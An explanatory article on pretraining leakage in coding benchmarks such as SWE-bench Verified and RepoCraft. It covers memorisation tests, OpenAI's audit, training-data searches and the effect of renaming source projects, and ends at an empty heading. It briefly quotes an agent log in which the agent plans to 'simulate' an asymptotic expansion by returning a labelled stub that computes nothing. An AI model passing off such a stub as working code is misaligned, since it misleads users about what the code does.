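# Paraphrasing project names and descriptions to reduce pretraining leakage in coding benchmarks

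## What is pretraining leakage in a coding benchmark?

Pretraining leakage, also called contamination, occurs when a language model's training data includes material that a benchmark later uses to test the model, whether tasks, answers, or the software projects behind them. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed because public code is useful for both testing and training models. One easy remedy is to disguise the project by giving it an invented name and rewording its description before the model receives the task.

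### From repository to training data

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, a long first phase in which a developer repeatedly adjusts it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. Nobody chooses which facts it should keep. The model can later reproduce some passages almost word for word, but it retains most of the rest only loosely. A model's training cutoff is the date after which material is absent from its training data.

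Much of that text is code from open-source repositories. A repository holds a software project's files and a record of every past change, and it is open-source if its licence lets anyone read, use and alter the code. Many are on GitHub, a website where users also report faults ("issues"), contributors propose changes ("pull requests"), and people discuss both.

Most developers do not disclose their training data, but *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the training set for the StarCoder2 models was built. The developers took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. They then added issues, pull requests, notebooks and documentation, for a total of more than 900 billion tokens. A training set like this can contain a bug report, the discussion of its cause, the fix, and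 the documentation for the broken function. A survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), calls the dataset the industry standard.

### How a repository becomes a test

A coding agent is a language model running inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it act on files. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a scaffold called SWE-Agent, which gives the model an editor, a search tool and a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time. The agent reads the task, then repeatedly searches or edits something and sees the result until it submits its work.

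The best-known benchmark for such agents is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They first selected the pull requests that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept the 2,294 pull requests that installed and ran, and that made at least one failing test pass.

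In each of these issue-fixing tasks, the agent receives the text of an issue and the codebase from before the fix, and must fix the issue. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the human-written fix, called the gold patch, changes about 33 of them and serves as the benchmark's reference answer. The benchmark scores the agent's fix with tests hidden from the agent while it works. Some of these tests fail before the fix and should pass after it. Others already passed and must still pass, which checks that the fix hasn't broken something else. The agent gets credit only if all the tests pass.

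Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were vague or unfairly graded. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI released 500 of the tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard benchmark.

One task in it comes from sympy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` with an error that the variable `kern` has no value yet. The hidden test calls `kernS` on the same input and checks that it returns the correct expression.

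In a rebuild-from-scratch task, the agent starts from an empty workspace and must recreate a project's functions from a project brief, which describes the software to build. One example in *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is Tomlparse, a reader for configuration files in the TOML format. Its brief consists of a requirements document and an "interface contract", which fixes the names and arguments of the functions that the tests will call. One requirement is that callers may supply their own converter for decimal numbers without changing how the software reads integers. A hidden test supplies Python's exact `Decimal` type as the converter and checks that 0.1 stays exactly 0.1. The agent has two hours, cannot reach code-hosting sites or install the original package, and scores only if the whole hidden suite passes.

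### Why benchmark makers choose popular projects

Both formats use tests to grade solutions, so a benchmark maker wants a source project (the real open-source project behind a task) with reliable tests. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular repositories because these tend to have better maintenance, clearer contributor guidelines, better test coverage and fuller documentation. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RPG*, had similar reasons for building their RepoCraft benchmark on six widely used projects. They paraphrased the projects' names and descriptions to limit leakage; scikit-learn, for instance, appears as "MLKit-Py". Even *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which was designed to resist contamination, draws its public tasks from maintained projects with many users, though it adds private code bought from startups. Tasks from popular projects are also more realistic. Fixing a fault that real users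 hit in software people depend on is better evidence of the ability to do useful work than solving a puzzle written for a benchmark.

Popular projects also get copied more. People clone them, paste their files into other projects, and quote them in tutorials and forum answers. A project's own history adds more copies, because successive versions of a file are nearly identical. Older training sets took a single snapshot of each repository, but newer ones often include every past version of every file. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) found that in a typical repository, all versions of all files contain about 19 times as much text as the current code alone. For 25 mature projects, including the 12 behind SWE-bench, the figure is 89 times.

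When maintainers merge a fix that a benchmark uses as an answer, later versions of the file repeat it, even as other lines change. Chopra found a SWE-bench fix in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. Software that groups near-identical files and keeps one from each group cuts this to about two copies, but the version it keeps may well contain the fix. These counts apply in full only to developers who train on whole version histories. Earlier studies show that exact repetition strengthens a model's memory, but how far near-copies do so is unsettled, and Chopra makes no claim about them.

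### Three kinds of leaked material

The simplest kind of leakage is when the pretraining data contains the exact answer. For an issue-fixing task, this means the gold patch or the hidden tests that came with it. In an audit published as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a task's identifier and a fragment of its description, which concerned an unnecessary database query in the web framework Django. The model produced the correct class and method, and the exact condition that the human fix had added. For a task that requires rebuilding a project from scratch, the source project's entire code is an answer, so a model that has memorized any working part of it has memorized part of the answer.

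The task text can leak too. In the same audit, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description when given only the task's identifier. Seeing the description helps a model less than seeing the solution, but a model that has read an issue has quite possibly also read the discussion below it, where people work out the cause. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched the training data of the openly documented StarCoder model and confirmed duplicates for 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It attributes the overlap to both datasets drawing on GitHub issues.

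The remaining kind of leakage is general knowledge of the project, including the inputs its functions require, its file layout, and its designers' preferences. Django alone supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, and five projects supply over 80%. Brand and Denain infer that models have probably learned the architecture and conventions of these codebases before they open a file.

This last kind slips through the usual formal definition. Write *D*_eval for the set of benchmark samples and *D*_construct for the data used to build the model. Zhou and colleagues count leakage as exact if the two sets share a member:

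*D*_eval ∩ *D*_construct ≠ ∅

They count leakage as semantic if a benchmark sample and a training sample are equivalent in meaning, even if the wording or variable names differ. Either test can catch a leaked patch or issue, but neither catches a tutorial on Django's forms, because the tutorial isn't equivalent to any benchmark sample. Yet a model trained on a thousand such tutorials may well find the right file sooner than one trained on none. The broader definition of leakage includes this material because it counts the source project as well as the tasks and answers.

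It is harder to say whether knowing a repository from pretraining should count against a model. A programmer who has used Django for ten years also knows where the username checks are, and an employer would consider that useful experience. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) acknowledge that models legitimately learn coding patterns in training, and that there is no standard baseline for how much a generally capable model should know. They therefore compare performance across similar tasks from different sources, and separate memory of a particular task from a bias towards particular repositories. A performance gap between Django and a less familiar project is evidence of familiarity, but it doesn't settle whether that familiarity should count against the model, because it is sometimes what users want.

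### From cue to score

Suppose the memory is there. It still has to come into play during the task, and renaming is an attempt to prevent that.

Leakage starts with a cue, which is anything in the task that can help a model recall what it saw in training, such as a name, a phrase or a file path. The cue leads to recognition, in which the model identifies the source project, whether or not it states the name. Recognition leads to recall, in which the model reproduces code, file locations or design choices from its training data. Recall then raises the model's score, at least where it would otherwise have failed.

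In another Django task from OpenAI's audit, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly ask for. An engineer working from the issue alone would have little reason to add it. But the codebase was recognisably Django, in a development version of release 4.1, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that a parameter of that name was introduced around then. OpenAI traces this knowledge to the release notes. The model therefore met the requirement using the third kind of material, general knowledge of the project, and did not need to have memorised the patch.

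Recall also varies in degree. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades it from the name of an affected file or symbol, through the logic of the repair, to lines of the patch or details of the tests. The benefit to the model ranges from less searching, if it remembers a file path, to a complete solution, if it remembers the patch.

Removing one cue prevents recognition only if the remaining cues are not enough to identify the project. In the sympy task, deleting the word "sympy" from the report still leaves the function name `kernS`, which few other projects are likely to share. Even if that is deleted too, the agent can still read the codebase, where Chen and colleagues list naming conventions, file layout and characteristic ways of writing code as further cues. In an invented example, a model could recognise a project 90% of the time from its name alone and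 80% of the time from its function names alone. If the two cues worked independently, the model would recognise the project 98% of the time with both visible, and hiding the name would reduce that only to 80%.

This is why an issue-fixing task needs more than a paraphrased name, an invented name shown to the agent in place of the real one. Namespace remapping, the stronger treatment, consistently replaces a codebase's own file, module, class and function names. In Chen and colleagues' version, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` wherever it occurs.

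A rebuild-from-scratch task has fewer cues to the project's identity, because the agent sees only the brief and never the original code. But the brief must be precise enough to test against, and those details can identify the project. In Tomlparse, the agent must provide a function called `loads` with an option called `parse_float`, and Python's standard TOML reader uses the same names. Yang and colleagues replace project names, author names and web addresses throughout their tasks, but they say this does not stop a model from recognising the project or recalling its code.

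### What the score is supposed to predict

Pretraining leakage matters mainly because people mostly want a SWE-bench score to predict how an agent will do on software it has never seen. General knowledge of Django is a real skill if the score is only meant to measure how well an agent repairs Django, but it introduces error into that prediction. Brand and Denain point out that most software engineers work on closed-source code, which models will not know, and that a benchmark built on famous projects may be easier than private work of similar complexity. OpenAI compares leakage to showing students the problems and solutions before the exam.

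SWE-bench checked for leakage in 2023 by comparing model performance on tasks from before and after the start of that year. It found little difference for most models. Claude 2, when given the right files, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The paper cites this as evidence that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing a later version of the code. That was a reasonable conclusion about the weak models of the time, but it did not hold for later ones. By February 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had passed 80%, and OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores, saying that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

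Ideally, we would measure the gap between a model's score on a familiar project and the score it would have got on the same task had it never seen that project. Almost no one can obtain the second score. For a model trained on Django, it would mean training another model without Django, which is expensive even for the few organisations able to do it. Renaming is an attempt to estimate that score without retraining. The memory of the project stays in the model, but the benchmark maker removes as many cues as possible that could trigger it.

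## How much do models remember of the projects used in benchmarks?

Hiding a project's identity is useful only if models remember the project, which they do to varying degrees. Some models can recite certain fixes almost exactly, and many know popular codebases well enough to guess where a bug is. For most individual tasks, though, nobody has shown that a model has memorized the answer.

Researchers used to test for memorization by examining the probabilities a model assigns to each token, as Ramos and colleagues did in a 2024 study of older bug collections. Liang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't get these probabilities from commercial models. Newer studies therefore examine what a model writes when the prompt doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer.

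### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of one file that needed editing. The models were given no code or list of files. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes. The average codebase in SWE-bench Verified has 764 Python files, so a random guess would almost never be correct.

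Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers repeated the test on 200 tasks from the rest of SWE-bench, on 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and on 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The paper's chart shows these results for three of the models:

| Tasks | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4.1 |
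|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 73% | 63% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 71% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 56% | 43% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 56% | 47% |

(The abstract gives 53% as the highest score outside SWE-bench, slightly below the chart.)

Liang and colleagues infer that models remember both particular tasks and the twelve SWE-bench repositories in general. Their chart supports the first inference better than the second. If familiarity with those repositories explained the high scores, models should also do especially well on newer issues from them, but they did about as well there as on NumPy or pandas. However, the paper's text gives 50–68% for the newer issues, while the chart shows 43–59%. If the higher figures are right, familiarity with the repositories explains more of the high scores.

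The difference could also come from the issues themselves. Reviewers had removed vague tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and a clear issue makes the faulty file easier to guess. The researchers compared codebase size and issue length across three benchmarks but did not include the 245 outside tasks, which may be harder.

Some issues also reveal the location. In one from scikit-learn, a user complains that the class `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects the option `store_cv_values`, and includes a script that begins `from sklearn import linear_model`. That line identifies the part of the project to look in. About 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified contain a file path or an import statement. Without them, o3 still scored 70%, against 50% on newer issues and 47% on other projects, so these clues do not explain the gap.

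A model usually has to know a project's layout to write a path exactly, and the prompt did not supply that layout. The result is therefore good evidence that models are familiar with the project, but a model can know where Django keeps its login code without remembering any particular fix to it. The prompt also named the project, so the test measures what models can recall once they know which project they are dealing with, not how easily they would recognise it under another name.

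### Reproducing missing code

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted every function that the gold patch changes. The model received the rest of the file, the issue and the names of the missing functions, but not their arguments or documentation, and had one attempt to write them in full. The researchers cut its answer into overlapping runs of five tokens and counted how many also occur in the true, fixed code:

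overlap = matching five-token runs ÷ all five-token runs in the answer

Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the highest of the eight models, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 27.6%, two versions of GPT-4o scored 13–14%, and o3-mini scored only 3.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 8.3% on SWE-bench Verified, only slightly above its 6.0% on other projects.

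A model could get a high overlap without remembering the fix, because most fixes change only a few lines of a function and reproducing the old, faulty version would match the rest. So the researchers compared each answer with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus's answers were about 6 percentage points closer to the fixed code than to the faulty code, and the difference was smaller for the other models. Most of the overlap therefore comes from code that the two versions share, which again reflects knowledge of the project. On the newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the faulty version, as expected if they had seen the old code but not the fix.

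The remaining test removed the issue text. The model saw only the lines of code just before the place where the gold patch makes a change, and had to continue from there. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Sonnet in 21.4%, the GPT-4o versions in about 18%, and o3-mini in 11.7%. This is better evidence of stored answers than the other two tests because the model had no description of the bug from which to deduce the fix.

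But the count is generous, because a task with several changed blocks counts if the model gets just one of them right, and a block may be a single line that many programmers would write next. The researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no score on unseen code from which to estimate how often a model succeeds by guessing.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's February 2026 audit tested recall more aggressively. For each of the 500 tasks, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the gold patch and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the same material out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It could change its strategy after each reply, rewrite the target model's instructions, and supply the opening words of the answer. A judge model graded how much new, task-specific information the target produced. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another judge checked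 the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed too much to the target.

The audit found strong evidence of memorization in all three models, but the published transcripts support different conclusions. Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's identifier, `django__django-11099`. It returned the new pattern that Django uses to check usernames and the correct line numbers for both places where the fix inserts it. The identifier doesn't contain enough information to work out these details, so the model must have memorized the fix.

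GPT-5.2 reproduced the gold patch less exactly than OpenAI suggests. On the task about an unnecessary database query, the model recalled the right two lines but not their position, and put them above an existing step that looks for the username under another field. There, they would make the function return too early whenever a program passes, say, an email address instead of a username.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code below it. The gold patch deletes both the comment and the code, but the model could have learned them from any copy of the file that predates the fix. GPT-5's question had also already described the behaviour that the fix removed. This transcript is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorized Astropy's code, but much weaker evidence that it has memorized the fix.

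The audit establishes that all three models remember some tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 produced strong evidence. Persistent questioning may also extract more than a model recalls while fixing a bug. The best link to actual scores is that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is what first made the company suspicious. One of them was the Django task with the unmentioned `edit_only` parameter.

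### Flawed tests are a separate problem

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified both because of leakage and because many of the remaining unsolved tasks were unfair. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16% of the whole benchmark.

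In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution does not need. For instance, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description omits. One sympy task describes a single fault in a function, but its tests cover three.

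On their own, these flaws lower scores and are not evidence of memory. But if no honest solver could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A model could score higher than 84% only by knowing information missing from the task, such as the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI therefore concluded that further progress would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases.

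### Searching the training data for copies

Where a model's training data is public, researchers can look for the tasks directly. Zhou and colleagues compared each Python benchmark task with the 12 million Python files in StarCoder's training data. They cut every text into overlapping two-token pieces and measured how many pieces two texts have in common. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of pieces, the similarity is

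*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|

The software flagged pairs that scored at least 0.7, and two people checked each flagged pair. For SWE-bench Verified, they confirmed 53 of the 59 and so counted 10.6% of the benchmark as leaked.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher figure, finding 78.9% of the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified in The Stack v2. This is partly because The Stack v2 is larger and later than the collection behind StarCoder. The searches also differed, since Zhou and colleagues looked for near-copies of a whole task, whereas Wu and colleagues looked for the fix inside the project's files. Suppose a patch has 200 distinct two-token pieces and appears word for word in a file that has 5,000. The similarity is 200 ÷ 5,000, or 0.04, so Zhou and colleagues' software would not flag it, even though training on that file would expose a model to the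 entire fix.

Neither figure measures how much a model remembers. In an experiment with APPS, a collection of programming puzzles, Zhou and colleagues found that a small version of StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on its first attempt, compared with 0.9% of the others. Leakage seems to have helped a lot in relative terms, but the model still failed more than 95% of the problems it had seen in training.

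BenchChecker extends the search to commercial models, whose training data is secret. Its first stage tests whether a model has seen a repository. The model receives the beginning of a snippet of code and produces many continuations, and scores a hit if one of them contains the exact target word. The researchers choose words that recur with the same surroundings in that repository, are rare elsewhere, and are hard to guess from the context. If *P*₀ is the chance of a hit on a repository that the model has never seen, the probability of getting at least *k* hits in *n* tries by luck is

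*p* = Σ (from *i* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) · *P*₀^*i* · (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tries out of *n*. For Python, the method worked best with *P*₀ at about 0.08. In 100 tries, a model would then get about 8 lucky hits, and would get 20 or more only about 0.01% of the time. (The actual method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.) By this test, every commercial model that Wu and colleagues examined had trained on all twelve repositories behind SWE-bench Verified.

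The second stage checks, without using the model, whether the fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. It first compares the code and, if the result is unclear, runs the task's tests with the later version of the code. On StarCoder2, whose training data is public, the two stages together caught 98% of the leaked tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. If a task is flagged, the model was very probably trained on the fix, but it may not be able to recall it.

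### Do models do better on tasks they have probably seen?

Wu and colleagues used these flags to recalculate the scores on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, counting only the tasks that BenchChecker had not flagged. These are the results for the best system built on each model:

| Model | All 500 tasks | Unflagged tasks only | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% |
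| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| Claude 4 (2025) | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% |

The relative fall is much smaller for newer models, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that these models generalise better. It is smaller partly because newer models have higher scores, so the same loss is a smaller share of the total. GPT-4 lost 9.5 percentage points and GPT-5 lost 7.4.

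The scores may also fall partly because the unflagged tasks are harder. Most fixes in the benchmark are older than the models' cutoffs, so a task usually goes unflagged because developers later removed or rewrote the code. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the benchmark but 14% of GPT-5's unflagged tasks. If GPT-5 had solved tasks of each difficulty at its usual rate, the harder mix alone would have lowered its score to about 68.7%. That accounts for around two-fifths of its fall, and memory could explain some or all of the rest.

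The paper's headline result, a relative fall of more than 20% on the one-to-four-hour tasks, is based on few tasks. The top system on the leaderboard solved 19 of all 42 such tasks (45%) and 9 of the 25 unflagged ones (36%). If it had solved two more of the unflagged tasks, the relative fall would have been 12%.

One study, however, found that a model did no better on benchmark tasks that resembled its training data. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the openly available model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B extra training on two million pull requests. They then measured how closely each task in SWE-bench Verified resembled the most similar of about 390,000 Python pull requests in that data, using a model that turns an issue and its fix into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The trained model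 solved 25% of the most similar fifth of tasks and 31% of the least similar fifth. If leakage were driving the score, it should have done best on the most similar tasks. Across all 500 tasks, the correlation between similarity and success was −0.061, which is not statistically significant.

This counts against the idea that any resemblance to training data raises scores, but it is only weak evidence about memory of the benchmark's own projects. Zhu and colleagues had already removed every SWE-bench repository from the new data, along with identical files and close matches to the gold patches. The comparison could not detect anything the model remembered of Django from its original pretraining. The extra training still raised the model's score from 17.6% to 30.6%, which shows that a model can improve a great deal without more exposure to the benchmark's projects.

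### When the issue contains the answer

A model can also match the gold patch because the issue describes the fix. Wu and colleagues examined 61 unflagged tasks that the top ten systems consistently solved, and found that 21 of the issues suggest the solution outright. In one, from the web framework Flask, the user writes that components called blueprints misbehave if they have an empty name, and that it would help if Flask raised a `ValueError`. The gold patch adds two lines that raise one if the name is empty. Any competent programmer would write nearly the same thing, so a close match on this task isn't evidence that the model remembers the patch.

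Systems can also fail tasks whose fixes they have probably seen. The researchers examined 30 flagged tasks that the top ten systems consistently failed. In 16 of them, the systems failed mainly because they looked for the bug in the wrong place. One such task needs a one-line change to the Django function that returns a time zone's name, but the leading system instead rewrote a function in Django's code for the PostgreSQL database.

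## How does RepoCraft paraphrase project names and descriptions?

RepoCraft is a benchmark in which agents rebuild six well-known Python projects from scratch. Researchers from Microsoft and three universities published it in September 2025 together with ZeroRepo, their system for generating whole codebases. Luo and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. RepoCraft grades each agent's library with the source project's own tests.

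### The six projects and their new names

| Source project | Paraphrased name | Purpose | Lines of code | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | MLKit-Py | Machine learning | 65,972 | 236 |
| pandas | TableKit | Analysing tables of data | 106,447 | 175 |
| sympy | SymbolicMath | Symbolic algebra | 218,924 | 192 |
| statsmodels | StatModeler | Statistical modelling | 83,325 | 234 |
| requests | HttpEasy | Sending web requests | 2,793 | 50 |
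| django | PyWebEngine | Building web applications | 109,457 | 165 |

The 1,052 tasks are separate checks on the finished code, so an agent builds only six libraries. It can still infer from each invented name what kind of software to write. Some names are closer to the originals than necessary. StatModeler differs from statsmodels by a few letters, and SymbolicMath is more or less what "sympy" abbreviates.

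In the main text, Luo and colleagues say they paraphrase project names and descriptions to "mitigate pretraining leakage". In the appendix, they state a stronger aim, to "prevent models from simply memorizing or retrieving solutions from training data". "Mitigate" is more accurate, because renaming a project doesn't remove what the model has already memorized.

The task instructions also forbid agents from directly reusing the original implementation. This may stop a model from openly copying a project it recognises. If it doesn't recognise the project, it can't identify which implementation to avoid and may still reproduce memorised code. The paper describes no check that agents followed the rule.

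### What the descriptions give away

A table in the appendix lists each project's paraphrased name, category, purpose and scope. MLKit-Py, for example, offers tools for data mining and classical machine learning but excludes deep learning and distributed systems.

Some of the wording makes the source project easy to guess. The entry for TableKit lists "DataFrame, Series" as example data structures. In pandas, a DataFrame is a table and a Series is a single column. Polars, a newer Python library, uses the same two names, but pandas is much better known. The entry for PyWebEngine mentions an ORM (which lets programmers work with a database through Python objects), along with routing, templating and admin support. Many web frameworks have one or two of these features, but a Python framework with all of them, including a ready-made admin site, sounds a lot like Django.

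Other entries resemble the projects' own descriptions. Django's website calls it a high-level framework that encourages rapid development, and the entry for PyWebEngine begins "High-level framework for rapid development". For years, scikit-learn's description was "simple and efficient tools for data mining and data analysis", which is very close to the entry for MLKit-Py.

It isn't clear whether any agent was given this text. Luo and colleagues say that the coding assistants they tested, such as Claude Code, began with "the repository description", which was also an input to their algorithm for choosing a library's features, but they don't print it. Microsoft's *RPG-ZeroRepo*, the front page of the code release, gives 27 February 2026 as the release date of the RepoCraft code. It lists the six projects by their real names and doesn't include the briefs either. The table's entries could therefore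 be the briefs themselves, summaries of them, or notes for human readers.

If agents did receive these entries, the paraphrasing did little to hide the identity of at least pandas and Django. RepoCraft includes no experiments on whether models recognize the paraphrased projects.

### From brief to score

For example, given the benchmark's brief for MLKit-Py, ZeroRepo first decides what the library should contain. It draws on the EpiCoder Feature Tree, a catalogue of about 1.5 million things that software can do. In each of 30 rounds, it retrieves the entries closest to the brief and samples others that it hasn't considered yet. The language model then chooses the useful ones and proposes any that are missing.

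ZeroRepo then groups the chosen features into modules, assigns them to folders and files, and specifies how data moves between them and which functions each file will have. Luo and colleagues call the result a Repository Planning Graph. ZeroRepo follows this graph when writing the code, so each function comes after whatever it depends on. It tests each function as it goes and makes up to eight attempts to debug it. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it produced 266 files and about 31,600 lines of code for MLKit-Py.

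The grading tasks come from scikit-learn's own tests. The researchers grouped the tests by module, sampled them, and dropped trivial ones, such as those for text formatting and version numbers. For each remaining task, they wrote a plain description of the algorithm under test.

One of the tests they collected is `test_pinball_loss_relation_with_mae`. Pinball loss measures the error in a predicted quantile, such as the price that 90% of houses will sell below. If *y* is the true value, *q* the prediction and α the quantile, the loss is

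*L* = α · max(*y* − *q*, 0) + (1 − α) · max(*q* − *y*, 0)

When α is 0.5, this equals half the absolute error |*y* − *q*|, and the test checks that the code preserves this relationship.

An agent's library might well include pinball loss under another name, such as `quantile_error`. So a grading program, also built on o3-mini, reads the description of the algorithm and searches the generated code for a function that seems to match. The model then judges five times whether the function implements the algorithm, and the grader uses the majority answer. If the answer is no, the grader searches again. After three failed attempts, it marks the algorithm as missing from the library.

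If the answer is yes, the grader rewrites scikit-learn's test to call `quantile_error` instead of the original function, keeps the inputs and expected results, and runs the rewritten test. The *voting rate* is the share of tasks for which the grader finds a matching function, and the *pass rate* is the share for which the rewritten test passes.

The renaming affects only the brief and, through it, the agent's work. The search, the vote and the tests all rely on material from the real project. That is safe as long as the agent never sees this material. (The appendix does mention writing the task descriptions so that models "could follow" them during generation, but the account of the experiments uses them only for grading.)

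*Coverage*, the benchmark's other main score, also depends on the real project. Luo and colleagues drew up a list of 47 categories from scikit-learn's official documentation. Software matches each feature of the generated library to the closest category, or to none, and a language model corrects the matches. If *C* is the set of categories, then

coverage = (categories in *C* with at least one matching feature) ÷ |*C*|

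ZeroRepo with o3-mini covered 46 of the 47 categories in MLKit-Py (97.9%). The categories include isotonic regression, biclustering and cross decomposition. A programmer who had never heard of scikit-learn could read that a library should support "classical supervised and unsupervised learning algorithms" and easily leave out all three. Nothing would be wrong with the resulting library, but its coverage would be lower. Its pass rate would be lower too, because an agent can't pass a test for an algorithm it leaves out. Unless the brief lists the required features, an agent can raise both scores by guessing what a particular real project contains, and the easiest way to guess that is to remember the project.

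### The main results

| System | Model | Coverage | Pass rate | Voting rate | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroRepo | o3-mini | 81.5% | 69.7% | 75.0% | 23,977 |
| ZeroRepo | Qwen3-Coder | 75.1% | 57.3% | 68.0% | 36,941 |
| Claude Code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.2% | 33.9% | 52.5% | 10,587 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.0% | 14.5% | 37.9% | 1,485 |
| Codex CLI | o3 pro | 28.4% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 612 |
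| OpenHands | o3-mini | 22.0% | 5.1% | 16.9% | 292 |
| Paper2Code | o3-mini | 21.7% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 548 |
| Human-written originals | – | – | 81.0% | 92.0% | 97,820 |

(These are averages over the six projects.)

The original projects passed only 81.0% of the tests, even though they contain every algorithm being tested. Most of the shortfall must come from the grader, which sometimes picks the wrong function or rewrites a test badly, so 81.0% is roughly the highest score an agent is likely to get.

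Human reviewers checked 100 rewritten tests for each system and found 90 correct for ZeroRepo and 91 for Claude Code. They also checked the majority vote on 200 tasks per system. The vote almost never rejected a correct function, but about 22% of the functions it accepted were wrong. These errors affected both systems about equally. When people graded a sample of 100 tasks, ZeroRepo still passed 62% and Claude Code 33%.

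ZeroRepo leads Claude Code by 27.3 percentage points in coverage and 35.8 in pass rate. But the two systems used models from different companies, trained on different data, so the gap combines the effects of the framework and the model. One model may also have memorized more of the six projects. The paper has no result for ZeroRepo with Claude 4 Sonnet or for Claude Code with o3-mini.

The command-line coding assistants (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenHands) also had web search, so they could find the source project even if the model didn't remember it. An agent that looks up how to design a Python library for tables will probably find the pandas documentation, which gives the real name. *Zero2Repo*, by contrast, blocks access to code-hosting sites. Web search is unlikely to explain ZeroRepo's lead, since Luo and colleagues gave it to ZeroRepo's rivals, but it makes the rivals'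 scores harder to interpret.

### No test of the renaming itself

Running the same agent twice, once with "MLKit-Py" in the brief and once with "scikit-learn", would test whether the new names affect its score. Luo and colleagues report no run under the real names, in the main text or the appendices, so we don't know how much the paraphrasing lowered scores, if at all.

They also didn't compare the generated code with the originals. A basic check would be to remove comments, standardise variable names, and look for long runs of identical tokens in the two codebases. It would miss recalled designs and loosely remembered code, but it would show whether agents had copied whole functions.

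The few samples in the paper give mixed evidence about leakage. ZeroRepo's file layout for MLKit-Py is clearly not a copy of scikit-learn's. It puts lasso regression in `lasso.py`, whereas scikit-learn keeps it in a file named after the coordinate-descent algorithm. In one log from a symbolic-algebra project, the agent was writing a function for asymptotic expansion, which approximates an expression by a series. It planned to "simulate" the expansion by returning the expression with a label attached, without computing any series, a stub it could write without having memorised sympy.

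On the other hand, some of scikit-learn's vocabulary appears in a project that supposedly had no connection with it. ZeroRepo's planned features for machine learning include "HistGradientBoosting", which begins the names of two scikit-learn classes, and "NuSVR", which is the name of another. These names may have come from the feature tree instead of the model's memory. ZeroRepo also gave its models the methods `fit` and `predict`, as scikit-learn does, but so many libraries do this that it's weak evidence.

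### Comparing frameworks on the same model

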